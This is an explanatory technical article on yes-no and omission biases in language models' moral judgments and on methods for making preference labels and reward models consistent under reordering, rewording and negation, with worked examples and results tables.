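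Omission bias also appeared in questions about making a personal sacrifice to help others. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that the models chose it about half the time when it required action and 99.25% of the time when it meant changing nothing. Testing only the second kind of question would make the models seem almost perfectly altruistic.

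The second study, with 474 people, added reworded versions in which "yes" and "no" traded places. Most of the models leaned towards "no", but people didn't. GPT-4o was the exception among the models in the preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*. The third study, with 491 people, found the same two biases in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. People's choices differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points between the "yes" and "no" versions, while the four models' gaps ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points.

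The interpretation of these gaps depends on the exact wording of the questions. 404 Media gives the example of a person on an important call whose roommate needs help. Answering "no" to both leaving the call and staying on it is a contradiction. But the article also describes pairs of the form "Am I the asshole for doing X?" and "Am I the asshole if I don't?", and answering "no" to both of those is coherent, because neither choice may be blameworthy. The human results make it less likely that this explains the whole gap, because people should also have given two "no" answers more often if the wording made them more likely.

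Survey researchers usually worry that respondents will agree with whatever a question proposes. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models for this tendency and instead found that they leaned towards "no", whether "no" expressed agreement or disagreement. In English, replacing the neutral labels A and B with "yes" and "no" increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

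### Evidence that post-training introduced the bias

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to behave like a helpful assistant, which is called post-training. In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: one without post-training, the ordinary chatbot, and Centaur, which other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. Dolan reports that the chatbot had strong omission and yes-no biases and the other two didn't. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases probably come from training models to be chatbots.

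The comparison is good evidence that post-training introduced the biases in Llama 3.1, but it covers only one model family and doesn't show which part of post-training was responsible. A model can also be unbiased and still be inconsistent. If it answers at random, it will say "yes" to each question half the time, but it will also contradict itself half the time.

Preference labels could plausibly produce this bias even if every annotator is careful. A label compares two answers to the same question. One annotator sees "Do you tell the parents?" and prefers the answer "no" because it sounds cautious. Another sees "Do you stay silent?" and prefers "no" for the same reason. Neither has seen the other question, so no label records that the two answers conflict. For training to discourage this bias, developers would have to add negated comparisons to the data or penalise conflicting answers directly.

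Maier similarly said in an interview with Dolan that people's ratings of a model's answers aren't enough to detect such biases, so developers should test for inconsistency systematically.

### Separating the word from the verdict

A model's "no" can reflect its verdict, a bias toward the word, or the word's position in the instructions. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these effects in ten newer models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, using 20 dilemmas taken mostly from Cheung and colleagues' materials. Huang asked the models either whether they approved of a course of action or whether they opposed it. Huang also varied whether the instruction read "yes or no" or "no or yes", and in other versions replaced the words with letters, such as A for yes and B for no.

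"Approve" and "oppose" are contraries, since a neutral judge does neither. Huang's measure of the bias amounts to p₀ + p₁ − 1, with "approve" and "oppose" in place of "should" and "should not". It was −0.91 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, so the model answered "no" to nearly every question of both kinds, as it would if it were neutral about nearly every dilemma.

The test with letters as answers rules this out. A neutral judge would still give the negative answer whether A or B stood for "no", but Sonnet's bias disappeared (the estimate was +0.04, not clearly different from zero). Huang attributes −0.70 of the original −0.91 to the word "no" and the other −0.21 to its position. The same test could show whether the small open models in Elkins and Chun's audit were biased toward the word "disagree".

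GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had the opposite problem. It scored −0.08 with "yes" and "no", which looks nearly coherent, but +0.42 with letters, so its probabilities of approving and of opposing the same act added up to about 142%. Neutrality can't explain a positive value. But when Huang replaced "approve" and "oppose" with two full questions about opposite courses of action, as Cheung and colleagues had done, the estimates fell to between +0.07 and +0.13 and were no longer clearly different from zero. The inconsistency may therefore come from the approve-oppose pair rather than from opposite questions in general.

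Reasoning reduced both problems but did not always remove them. It moved Sonnet 4.5's score 0.70 closer to zero, and it reduced Luna's from +0.42 to +0.22 at the highest reasoning setting. With maximum reasoning, Claude Opus 5 had only small biases of every kind.

Newer models have come out since Cheung and colleagues and Elkins and Chun ran their tests, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. Huang also tested several newer models but found no steady improvement from older to newer ones. All 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting had at least one measurable bias, so each new model needs to be tested separately.

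Huang also had the models give open-ended responses about what they would do, instead of choosing from fixed answers, and used two other models to record which course each response chose. Both recorded a clear choice in 97.5% of 23,035 responses. Their labels differed only on whether a response had made a choice, never on which choice it had made. In Elkins and Chun's test, GPT-4o mini was also better at identifying the direction of a verdict than at telling whether there was one. A developer could therefore let a model record the direction and have people check the responses that seem undecided.

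However, Huang's instructions required the models to choose, so even a model that would have rated both courses permissible had to pick one. A preference label that records only that choice doesn't show whether the model would have rated the other course permissible or wrong.

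## Relabelling data so that the constraints hold

Developers who find contradictions in a set of preference labels can change the labels before training a model on them. In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu and colleagues introduced REPAIR, a method that turns noisy comparisons into a ranking, then replaces the original labels with every comparison the ranking implies. The new labels can't contradict one another, but they can still be wrong, and some of the contradictions REPAIR removes may have reflected honest disagreement.

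### Scoring a judge's consistency

Liu and colleagues first needed a way to measure consistency. Their scores cover every pair that a judge can form from N options, where F names the better option and G the worse one:

Order score = share of the N(N − 1)/2 pairs for which F(x; a, b) = F(x; b, a)

Negation score = share of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs for which G(x; a, b) ≠ F(x; a, b)

The order score is 100% minus the flip rate after the options are swapped. A judge who tosses a coin for every answer gets about 50% on both scores, and a judge who always names the first option gets 0%. Neither score corrects for the noise floor.

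A third score, transitivity, is the share of random groups of five options whose comparisons contain no cycle. Five options form ten pairs, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns, and 120 of these have no cycle. A judge who tossed a coin for each pair would score about 12%. But a judge who always names the first option can score 100%, because the published algorithm compares each pair in only one order, so the judge's "ranking" is the order of the list. This may be why Mistral 7B scored 95% for transitivity on pairs of summaries but only 60% on the order score.

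Ten models, all now old, had order scores from 53% to 78% and negation scores from 49% to 85% on those summaries. Llama 3 8B had one of the best order scores (76%) but the worst negation score, so one score is a poor predictor of the other.

Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, tested negation on whole rankings by having five models rank the four answers to each exam question from best to worst and then from worst to best. GPT-4o's second list was the exact reverse of its first for 45% of the questions, and the figure for every other model was 34% or lower.

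### Repairing six labels

Suppose an annotator judges the doctor's three options, which are to tell the parents (T), keep the confidence (K) or persuade the teenager to tell them (P). The annotator compares every pair in both orders:

| Shown first | Shown second | Annotator's choice | Label after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | K | P | P |
| K | P | P | P |
| K | T | K | K |
| T | K | K | K |
| P | T | P | P |
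| T | P | T | P |

REPAIR has four steps:

1. Calculate each option's win-loss rate, which is its wins minus its losses, divided by its number of comparisons. P has three wins and one loss, so its rate is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. The rate is (2 − 2)/4 = 0 for K and (1 − 3)/4 = −0.5 for T.
2. Rank the options by their rates, which gives P, K, T.
3. Write out every comparison that the ranking implies, in both orders. Leave out any pair with equal rates. Here this produces the same six comparisons with one label reversed, the last in the table.
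4. Add a negated copy of each comparison, which asks for the less acceptable option and gives the loser as the answer. The set now has 12 labels.

The last step is safe for "more acceptable" and "less acceptable", though not for every moral word. REPAIR does not address framing, but a developer could pool the labels from equivalent wordings before the first step.

The annotator's two answers about P and T don't favour either option. Without K, P and T would both have a rate of zero and REPAIR would drop the pair. P wins only because it beat K and K beat T. That inference is sensible if all the answers reflect a single ranking. But it makes the label for P and T depend on a third option, which violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, one of the principles Zhao and colleagues use to test whether rankings are consistent.

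A Bradley-Terry reward model would reach the same ranking without repair. Its best fit to the six original labels gives P a 68% chance of beating K, K a 68% chance of beating T, and P an 82% chance of beating T. Training on the repaired labels would push all three figures towards 100%, so repair mostly adds certainty for this kind of reward model. Repair is more useful for a pairwise judge, which can learn contradictory answers.

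### A test on summaries

Liu and colleagues tested REPAIR on people's choices between summaries of the same text. None of the data concerned moral questions. The labels contained few cycles, so the team reversed 10% of the labels at random to simulate noise. Repair increased the set from 14,800 comparisons to 30,900, and adding negated copies doubled it to 61,800. If every repaired pair appears in both orders, the 30,900 comparisons cover about 15,450 pairs, so most of the first increase seems to come from swapped copies rather than from new comparisons inferred from the rankings.

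The team then trained Llama 3 8B as a pairwise judge on each version and tested it on 200 items:

| Training data | Agreement with people | Transitivity | Order score | Negation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 81.1% | 70.2% | 63.8% |
| Noisy labels | 70.3% | 91.9% | 88.4% | 61.0% |
| Repaired labels | 70.1% | 95.4% | 91.2% | 60.8% |
| Repaired labels and negated copies | 69.7% | 95.2% | 90.5% | 87.9% |

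The clearest result is for negation, where the score stayed near 61% until training included negated questions, and then rose by 27 points. Liu and colleagues found a similar rise, from 63% to 86%, in judging which document best answered a search query. So a judge that learns to name the better option doesn't automatically learn to name the worse one.

The evidence on order is weaker. Most of the improvement came from training on the noisy labels, and repair added only 2.8 points. In a second test, Liu and colleagues cut the repaired set to the size of the noisy one, and repair raised the order score by 9.3 points, from 79.6% to 88.9%. But training on the noisy labels had given a score of 88.4% in the first test. This 8.8-point difference between the noisy-label scores is about as large as the effect of repair, so the true size of that effect is uncertain.

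The experiment also doesn't show whether the ranking step was necessary. Liu and colleagues didn't train a judge on the noisy labels plus swapped and negated copies of them. Those copies alone might have produced most of the gains.

Agreement with people stayed at about 70%, although repair was supposed to correct errors. One likely reason is that random reversals rarely change which option has more support. If 80% of labels favour a summary and a random 10% of all labels are then reversed, 74% still favour it. Removing these reversals therefore makes little difference to a judge that only has to pick the option with more support.

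Errors in moral labels are harder to correct, because the wording of a dilemma can bias them all in the same direction. REPAIR doesn't remove this bias, because labels that are all biased the same way don't contradict each other.

REPAIR can also multiply a mistake. Suppose someone thinks T is best and K is worst, and the dataset contains only two of their labels. One correctly ranks P above K, and the other mistakenly ranks K above T. REPAIR ranks the options P, K, T and writes out 12 comparisons, including the negated ones. Eight of them are wrong, but the set still gets perfect scores for order, negation and transitivity.

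### Changing as few labels as possible

Another approach is to choose the ranking that reverses the fewest labels. For the six labels above, that ranking is again P, K, T, with one reversal. The two methods can differ when annotators compare only some of the pairs. Suppose answers X and Y each beat A, A beats B, and B beats C and D. These five labels are consistent, so the fewest-reversals method changes none of them. But A has one win and two losses, while B has two wins and one loss. REPAIR therefore ranks B above A, reversing the label that A beats B even though no other label contradicted it.

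Liu and colleagues acknowledge that win-loss rates ignore indirect comparisons. They also tried a Bradley-Terry model and Elo, the chess rating system, in the ranking step, and both gave slightly higher scores. Win-loss rates have the advantage of leaving two options tied if each has only lost to the same rival, whereas Elo would rank one above the other depending on which loss it processed first.

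The fewest-changes rule can also take account of confidence. Suppose a judge prefers P to K with 60% confidence, K to T with 90% and T to P with 80%. All three win-loss rates are zero, so REPAIR would discard the whole case. Weighting each label by the log-odds of the judge's confidence in it gives weights of 0.41, 2.20 and 1.39. The repair that reverses the smallest total weight puts K above P, which gives the ranking K, T, P.

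Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, apply this idea to factual questions. One of their examples is a model that accepts that a sparrow is a bird and that birds have feet, but denies that sparrows have feet. Their system, ConCoRD, uses a second model to estimate which answers conflict, and a constraint solver to find the best set of answers. For yes-or-no answers, the solver in effect minimises this cost:

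β × (log-odds of each overturned answer) + (1 − β) × (−ln(1 − q) for each broken constraint)

Here q is the system's confidence in a constraint. If β is 1, the original answers stay unchanged. If β is 0, only consistency matters, and all six strict rankings of P, K and T are equally good.

Weighted constraints would suit framing invariance, because developers often can't be sure that two wordings are equivalent. Suppose a judge picks T with 80% confidence under one wording and K with 75% confidence under another, and β is 0.5. If we leave out the common factor of 0.5, the penalty for overturning the weaker verdict is 1.1. The penalty for leaving the conflict in place is 4.6 if the developer is 99% sure that the wordings are equivalent, so the solver overturns the weaker verdict. If the developer is only 60% sure, that penalty falls to 0.9, and the solver keeps both verdicts.

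For the smaller of two models, ConCoRD raised F1, a measure of accuracy, from 0.83 to 0.91 and consistency from 0.84 to 0.92. When Mitchell and colleagues replaced the estimated constraints with correct ones, consistency rose to 0.93 but F1 fell to 0.86.

ConCoRD corrects a model's answers at inference time, so its results don't test relabelled training data. Mitchell and colleagues also chose β by checking results against known facts. A developer with moral labels has no such facts and would have to choose β another way.

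The fewest-changes rule made almost no difference when Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, used it to rank eight summarising systems from the verdicts of four language-model judges. It improved agreement with human rankings for one judge, reduced it for another and left two unchanged, compared with a simple count of wins. Each change was equivalent to reordering a single pair of systems. The rule had little to repair because only 0.8% to 4.1% of groups of three summaries contained a cycle. But between a third and two-thirds of the documents had at least one cycle, depending on the judge and the criterion. Gupta and Kumar conclude that cycles are more useful for finding documents that a person should check.

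### Removing or softening doubtful labels

Reversing a label assumes that the opposite label is right. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data and found that removing suspect pairs generally worked better than reversing their labels. In one method, a pair was suspect if most of six reward models preferred the rejected answer. On a safety dataset, a separate reward model gave the trained model's answers an average score of 6.3 without cleaning, 8.5 after removal and 3.2 after reversal.

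Yeh and Li looked at some of the suspect pairs to see why. Some labels were correct. In other cases the request was too vague for a good answer, or both answers were harmful, so neither label was worth learning. The six reward models provided an external check on the labels, whereas REPAIR relies on contradictions within the data. The result is still a reason to be cautious about reversing labels automatically, particularly in moral cases where both options may be bad.

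*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) removes labels that prevent a consistent ranking. It treats a pair as a tie if the verdict changes with the order of the answers, finds groups of answers linked by cycles, and ranks the answers in each group by their number of wins, counting a tie as a win for both. It then drops every label that doesn't fit the ranking, about 20% of the data. With judges trained on the remaining labels, 50.5% of answers were in cycles, compared with 64.3% for judges trained on all the labels. Agreement with people rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

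Removal can also discard labels that nobody disputed. In the doctor's case, ELSPR would count two wins for P and one each for K and T. It would then treat K and T as tied and drop both labels that put K above T, although the annotator gave the same answer in both orders. These are the results of five treatments of the six labels:

| Treatment | P and K | K and T | P and T |
|---|---|---|---|
| REPAIR | P twice | K twice | P twice |
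| Fewest changes | P twice | K twice | P twice |
| ELSPR | P twice | Both labels dropped | P once |
| Soft labels | 100% for P | 100% for K | 50% for each |
| Return to a person | P twice | K twice | Ask again |

A soft label records the share of verdicts that each option received. The training penalty is the average of the penalties for the two possible labels, weighted by those shares. Soft labels preserve the split between P and T but not its cause. A 50% label could come from someone who finds the options equal, someone who answers by position, or two people with opposite convictions.

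### Asking a person again

An annotator can tell these cases apart if the form has an answer for each, so developers who return the pair P and T to an annotator can offer "equally acceptable", "I can't compare them" and "it depends on a fact I don't have" as answers. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) also recommends checking a model's preferences against human judgments where possible.

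The main drawback of having people recheck labels is the time it takes. The graduate students in Feng and colleagues' study took an average of 10.4 minutes to compare two closely matched chatbot answers, so rechecking 1,000 such pairs once would take about 173 hours. People aren't consistent either. For these answers, Feng and colleagues had to change an average of at least 6.5 of the students' 30 verdicts per question to reach a consistent ranking with ties allowed, though some of this reflects disagreement between students.

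Developers should probably avoid showing annotators their earlier answers. An annotator who sees a contradiction may change whichever answer is easier to change. Developers would do better to ask the question again, and to ask for reasons only after the annotator has answered.

### Disagreement that isn't a mistake

Repair works best if a single strict ranking lies behind the labels. If an annotator finds all three of the doctor's options equally acceptable but has to choose, the six answers may be random. If they are, the three win-loss rates will all be equal only 16% of the time, and in the other 84% REPAIR will record at least one preference the annotator doesn't have.

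Allowing ties doesn't solve the problem if some values are incomparable. Suppose an annotator can't rank telling the parents (T) against keeping the confidence (K), because loyalty to the teenager and the parents' right to know seem too different to weigh. A fourth option, W, is to warn the teenager before telling the parents. The annotator thinks W is better than T but still can't rank it against K. If "can't rank" meant "exactly equal", W and T would both equal K, so W couldn't be better than T.

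If the annotator has to choose, the answers about K may depend on the order in which the options are shown, while W beats T in both orders. The win-loss rates for W, K and T are then 0.5, 0 and −0.5, so REPAIR would record W as better than K and K as better than T, neither of which the annotator believes. A repair that allows ties would also have to change at least one judgment, because no ranking with ties fits all three.

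Recording a separate verdict for each value would keep more of this information. *Back to Blackwell* (2026) found that a language-model judge produced fewer cycles when it compared answers separately on each checklist item than when it gave one overall verdict. Some cycles remained, so conflicting criteria probably explain only part of the inconsistency.

Contradictions can also come from combining the labels of people who are each consistent. Suppose four annotators rank the doctor's options as follows:

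| Annotator | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | K | T |
| 2 | K | T | P |
| 3 | T | P | K |
| 4 | P | K | T |

Three of the four annotators prefer P to K, three prefer K to T, and they split evenly on P and T. This is the same pattern as the six labels from one annotator, and REPAIR again ranks the options P, K, T. But here it reverses four of the 12 original judgments, even though no annotator made a mistake or contradicted themselves.

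Disagreement like this is common in preference data. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that annotators preferred different answers on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in another. In a sample of these pairs, errors in the answers contributed to only 14% of the disagreements in the first dataset and 24% in the second. More often, annotators wanted different amounts of detail, read a vague request differently or, in the first dataset, disagreed about whether a model should refuse for safety reasons.

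Reward models trained on the majority's choice favoured one answer about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. Training on every annotator's label didn't fix this, which suggests softer labels alone aren't enough. Zhang and colleagues had more success with a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, so it can represent an answer some people like and others dislike.

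The Moral Machine is an online experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car should kill. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, fitted several rankings at once to these choices. The largest, which accounts for 59% of comparisons, favours sparing children and pregnant women. A second, with 26%, favours sparing doctors and executives over them. A third accounts for the remaining 15%. Repairing the pooled labels would produce one ranking and hide the minority views.

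These figures are shares of comparisons, so they don't show how many people hold each view. Several rankings can also be a sign of confusion. Chawla and colleagues found them in some language models' judgments of city populations, where one model placed Denver 3rd in two of its rankings and 41st in another. They say the rankings still need independent validation. Statistical fit alone can't show that each ranking is a moral outlook.

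Keeping a separate ranking for each annotator avoids some of these problems. Developers can check one person's labels at a time for consistency, and in the four-person example they would find nothing to repair. But each annotator must compare enough pairs to produce a usable ranking, and a single person's labels are noisier than a group's. Separate rankings also don't help with ties or incomparable values, which can occur within one person's judgments.

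Developers still have to decide what a model should learn from rankings that conflict. It could follow the most common one, give each some weight, or tell users that people disagree. The checks can't settle this, because annotators 1, 2 and 3 would all pass them.

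## Building the constraints into a reward model

Consistent labels don't guarantee a consistent reward model, because the model also has to score cases and wordings that no label covers. Developers can build a constraint into the model's structure, so that bad training data can't break it, or add a term to the training loss that penalizes violations. The first method is enough for order invariance, but rewording and negation need penalties, which can make a model more consistent but less accurate.

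### Reading one answer or two

A reward model that takes one answer at a time as input gives "tell the parents" the same score whether it comes first or second. Its training loss, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), doesn't depend on the order either, so training on swapped copies of a label adds no information. Swapped copies are still useful for testing. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, counts each test comparison in both directions, with opposite labels, when it checks whether predicted probabilities match outcomes.

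A model that reads both answers in one text has no such protection. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to the design of language models, which encode each word's position and process each word using only the words before it. If T comes first, the model processes "keep the confidence" (K) with T as context, but processes T without K.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) warns that the usual training loss for models that compare two answers may itself cause position bias. If the data always list the chosen answer first, a model can get a perfect loss by always picking the first. Randomising the order removes this shortcut, but Zhang and colleagues note that the output is still highly asymmetric.

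### Subtracting the reversed comparison

Let f(a, b) be the log-odds that a model gives to answer a when it reads a first and b second. Developers can make any such model order-invariant by running it in both orders and subtracting:

g(a, b) = [f(a, b) − f(b, a)] / 2

Exchanging a and b exchanges the two terms, so g(b, a) = −g(a, b), and the same answer wins in either order.

This is the same arithmetic as averaging a judge's log-odds over two orders, but developers can train the model on g from the start, so that position effects cancel before the model learns from a label. Any f is the sum of g and a second part, [f(a, b) + f(b, a)]/2, which is the position bias for that pair. Subtraction removes this bias even when it varies between pairs, say from 0.8 for short cases to 2 for long medical ones, which a single estimate of β can't do. Other biases remain. If f gives shorter answers an advantage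 in both orders, g will too.

The main drawback of comparing answers in pairs is computing time. Scoring 64 answers separately takes 64 model runs, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 4,032, each about twice as long. *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024) raises a similar concern about averaging probabilities over both orders, and instead tries estimating one bias term, which takes less computation.

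Developers don't need the subtraction if they have a judge's probabilities for every pair in both orders and only want to fit one score per option to them. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (2025) proves that averaging the two orders before fitting doesn't change the best-fitting scores.

Order invariance still allows cycles, such as one in which persuading the teenager to tell the parents (P) beats K, K beats T and T beats P. *Fine-grained Analysis of Non-parametric Estimation for Pairwise Learning* (2023) tested a model of the form f(a, b) − f(b, a) on simulated cyclic preferences. The model stayed accurate, while one that subtracts one score from another failed. For moral labels, the ability to fit cycles is useful if they come from combining people with different views, and harmful if they come from one person's slips.

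Zhang and colleagues' General Preference Model can represent cycles without reading answers in pairs. It reads each answer once and gives it a list of numbers. In the simplest version, with two numbers per answer, the log-odds that a beats b are:

s(a, b) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

Swapping a and b reverses the sign. If the second number is always 1, the formula reduces to a₁ − b₁, which is the Bradley-Terry model. If P, K and T are three points evenly spaced around a circle, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), each beats the next with log-odds of 0.87, or a probability of 70%. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the full model predicted cyclic preferences almost perfectly, while a Bradley-Terry model did no better than guessing. The full model also beat Bradley-Terry on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

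### A different kind of order consistency

Sun and colleagues use the term "order consistency" for something else. A learned reward r̂ is order-consistent in their sense if it ranks any two answers the same way as the true reward r:

(r̂(a) − r̂(b)) × (r(a) − r(b)) > 0

A reward model that always ranks the worse option higher is order-invariant, but it fails Sun and colleagues' condition every time. The condition is therefore about validity, and developers can't check it directly because nobody observes the true reward. Sun and colleagues prove that a model that nearly always agrees with the labels will usually agree with the true ranking. The proof assumes that annotators are right at least half the time, and more often when the gap between the answers is large. This assumption is reasonable when annotators' mistakes are random, but it fails for a moral case whose wording pushes most annotators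 towards the wrong answer.

They call what happens under a swap antisymmetry, and the Bradley-Terry model enforces it by using a difference of scores. They argue that developers don't need this structure and propose a classifier that reads each answer alone and predicts whether it won its comparison, with the log-odds of winning as the reward. Such a classifier might give T a 70% chance of winning and K a 60% chance, which can't both be right if T and K faced only each other. But T still scores higher in either order, so the classifier is order-invariant even though its probabilities aren't coherent.

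### Why rewording and negation get through

None of these structures connects the scores for two different texts. Suppose a reward model scores T at 1.0 and K at 0.5 for one description of the doctor's case, but T at 0.4 and K at 0.9 for an equivalent description. The verdict changes from T to K, although the model is order-invariant on both descriptions.

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, wrote three versions of each request and had 24 reward models rank the same four answers for each version. The most accurate model that scores answers separately, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, gave the same ranking all three times for 58% of requests overall and 57% of those in the safety category. Noise can't explain the changes, since such a model returns essentially the same score whenever it is given the same text. The standard is strict, though, because a ranking that swaps two closely matched answers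 even once counts as a failure.

Scoring answers separately still seems to help. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model that ranked all four answers at once, was about as accurate on pairs (69.8% against 70.0%) but gave the same ranking after rewording only 16% of the time. Zhou and Li note that inaccuracy and inconsistency under rewording are separate failures.

The structure doesn't enforce consistency under negation either. If the question changes from "Which is more acceptable?" to "Which is less acceptable?", the scores of T and K should swap. A reward model that ignores the word "less" will reward the wrong answer, whichever order the options come in.

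Reward models usually start out as language models, which often mishandle negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), models changed a previously correct answer in only 28.9–62.6% of cases when the question was negated. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that models represent the negation internally and that their probabilities tend to shift in the right direction, but often by too little to change the answer. Llama 3.1 favoured the right answer to negated prompts 50.5% of the time, which is about chance. A penalty may therefore only have to strengthen an existing signal.

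### Penalising different scores for the same meaning

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested ten leading reward models on altered versions of RewardBench, where a model has to score a chosen answer above a rejected one. They paraphrased the texts, added typing errors or quotation marks, translated them into Spanish and back, or deleted a random word. Accuracy often fell sharply. On mathematical problems, swapping the format of the two answers reduced one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. Deleting a random word is not safe for moral cases, because the word could be "not".

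To make reward models more stable, Wu and colleagues added a form of consistency regularization. For a request x, an answer y with a human score s, and a paraphrase ỹ of that answer, the loss is:

(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

The first term is the label loss, which keeps the score close to the annotators' score. The second penalises any difference between the scores of the answer and its paraphrase, and α, which Wu and colleagues set to 10, controls how much that difference matters. They compared this with plain data augmentation, which treats the paraphrase as another labelled answer:

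(r(x, y) − s)² + (r(x, ỹ) − s)²

Both losses are zero if the model gives both texts the right score, but they rank mistakes differently. Suppose the annotators' score is 4:

| Score for the answer | Score for the paraphrase | Loss with the penalty | Loss with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

With the penalty, two equally wrong scores have a lower loss than one right score and one wrong one, whereas with augmentation they have a higher loss. The penalty therefore makes scores more stable partly by accepting errors in the original scores.

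Wu and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2, a set of human-scored answers from open-ended conversations. They paraphrased only the answers, because paraphrasing the requests had worked less well in early trials. In the doctor's case, this would mean rewording "tell the parents" but not the description of the teenager. The experiment is therefore only indirect evidence about framing invariance, which mostly concerns the description. Deciding which wordings are equivalent also remains a problem, since a language model wrote the paraphrases and Wu and colleagues checked only a few by hand.

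### Steadier and less accurate on safety

RewardBench's Safety subset tests whether a reward model prefers a refusal when refusing is appropriate. This is narrower than moral judgment, but closer to it than the other subsets. These are the results:

| Measure | Standard training | Data augmentation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original texts | 84.6% | 79.8% | 78.9% |
| Accuracy on altered texts | 75.3% | 72.6% | 73.1% |
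| Drop in points, all alterations | 9.2 | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| Drop in points, paraphrases | 11.8 | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| Drop in points, other alterations | 9.1 | 7.4 | 5.8 |

The penalty reduced the accuracy gap between the original and altered texts from 9.2 to 5.8 points, but only because accuracy fell more on the original texts (by 5.7 points) than on the altered ones (from 75.3% to 73.1%). A developer who looked only at the gap would choose the model with the penalty, even though it is worse on both kinds of text.

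Both the penalty and augmentation seem to have improved accuracy on paraphrased safety questions, and augmentation, the simpler method, did better. Subtracting the drops caused by paraphrasing from the original accuracies gives about 73% for standard training, 75% for the penalty and 77% for augmentation. The losses came from the other alterations, such as typing errors. Paraphrasing also lowered the standard model's accuracy more on Safety than on any other subset, which suggests that judgments about refusing are especially sensitive to wording.

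Wu and colleagues suggest that the penalty failed to raise accuracy on Safety because HelpSteer2 contains no explicit safety examples. That can't be the whole explanation, since they note that HelpSteer2 contains no explicit coding or arithmetic examples either, yet accuracy on altered reasoning questions improved. Training on moral labels might avoid this failure, but the experiment doesn't show that it would.

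The penalty worked better on the other three subsets. Each cell gives the accuracy on altered texts, with the drop from the original texts in brackets:

| Subset | Standard | Data augmentation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 78.3% (15.3) | 80.8% (12.2) | 82.6% (7.9) |
| Chat Hard | 54.1% (16.6) | 54.6% (12.9) | 57.7% (8.7) |
| Reasoning | 65.9% (20.7) | 67.0% (18.2) | 69.1% (15.8) |

Accuracy on the original texts fell here too, by 1.7 to 4.2 points. On Chat Hard, where the differences between answers are subtle, the penalty hardly changed the drop for paraphrases (6.4 points against 6.6), even though paraphrases were the only alterations it used in training. The improvement there was on alterations the model had never seen. Wu and colleagues see this as a sign that the method generalises well, which seems fair, but it also means that a paraphrase penalty doesn't reliably make a model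 invariant to paraphrase.

### Effects on the model that the rewards train

Reward models are mainly used to guide other models. Wu and colleagues had their reward models pick the best of 64 answers written by a language model, and in a second test they trained that model on the picks. Llama 3 70B, as judge, preferred the output obtained with the penalised reward model over that obtained with the standard one in up to 59% of cases. When they compared only answers of nearly equal length, the figures were 58%, 57% and 52% in three settings. Each setting had only 100 to 250 comparisons, so the 52% could easily be due to chance. Llama 3 70B had also written the training paraphrases, so a human judge or a model from another family would have been more convincing.

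*The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that an inconsistent reward model can harm the model it trains. Its test pairs two requests that look alike but need different answers, such as questions about the primary colours in additive and subtractive colour models. Standard reward models matched the answer to the request 53.6% of the time, barely better than chance, while people did so 82.8% of the time.

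Shen and colleagues then trained one chatbot with a standard reward model and another with a reward model given extra training on such pairs. Human raters scored the second chatbot's answers higher for usefulness (57.8% against 50.9%), but about the same for relevance and factual accuracy. Some of the gain may come from the extra training rather than from consistency. The same kind of training raised reward models' accuracy on ordinary comparisons by only one point, so the usual tests would barely have shown the difference.

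Consistency here means responding to a small change that matters, whereas Wu and colleagues' penalty trains a model to ignore irrelevant changes. A moral reward model needs to do both, and training it for one may make it worse at the other.

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, reworded the request instead of the answer. Their reward models watch a robot attempt a task described in words and score its progress from 1 to 5. The training loss includes a penalty on the variance of the scores across several descriptions of the same task:

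label loss + λ × variance of r across the wordings

Penalizing the variance of the scores extends Wu and colleagues' penalty to any number of wordings, since the variance for two wordings is a quarter of the squared difference. In the most demanding test, some wordings described the robot's action and others described the goal. With this training, the share of attempts that received both a failing and a passing score fell from 20% to 5.7%, and the average error fell from 1.02 points to 0.37.

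The penalty probably accounts for only part of the improvement, because the starting model had no special training in scoring robots. An existing robot reward model of the same size gave contradictory scores to 8.6% of attempts in this test, with an average error of 0.46. When the rewordings only replaced words with synonyms, this existing model was slightly steadier than the model with the penalty (3.4% compared with 4.2%), so good labels alone may provide much of the stability.

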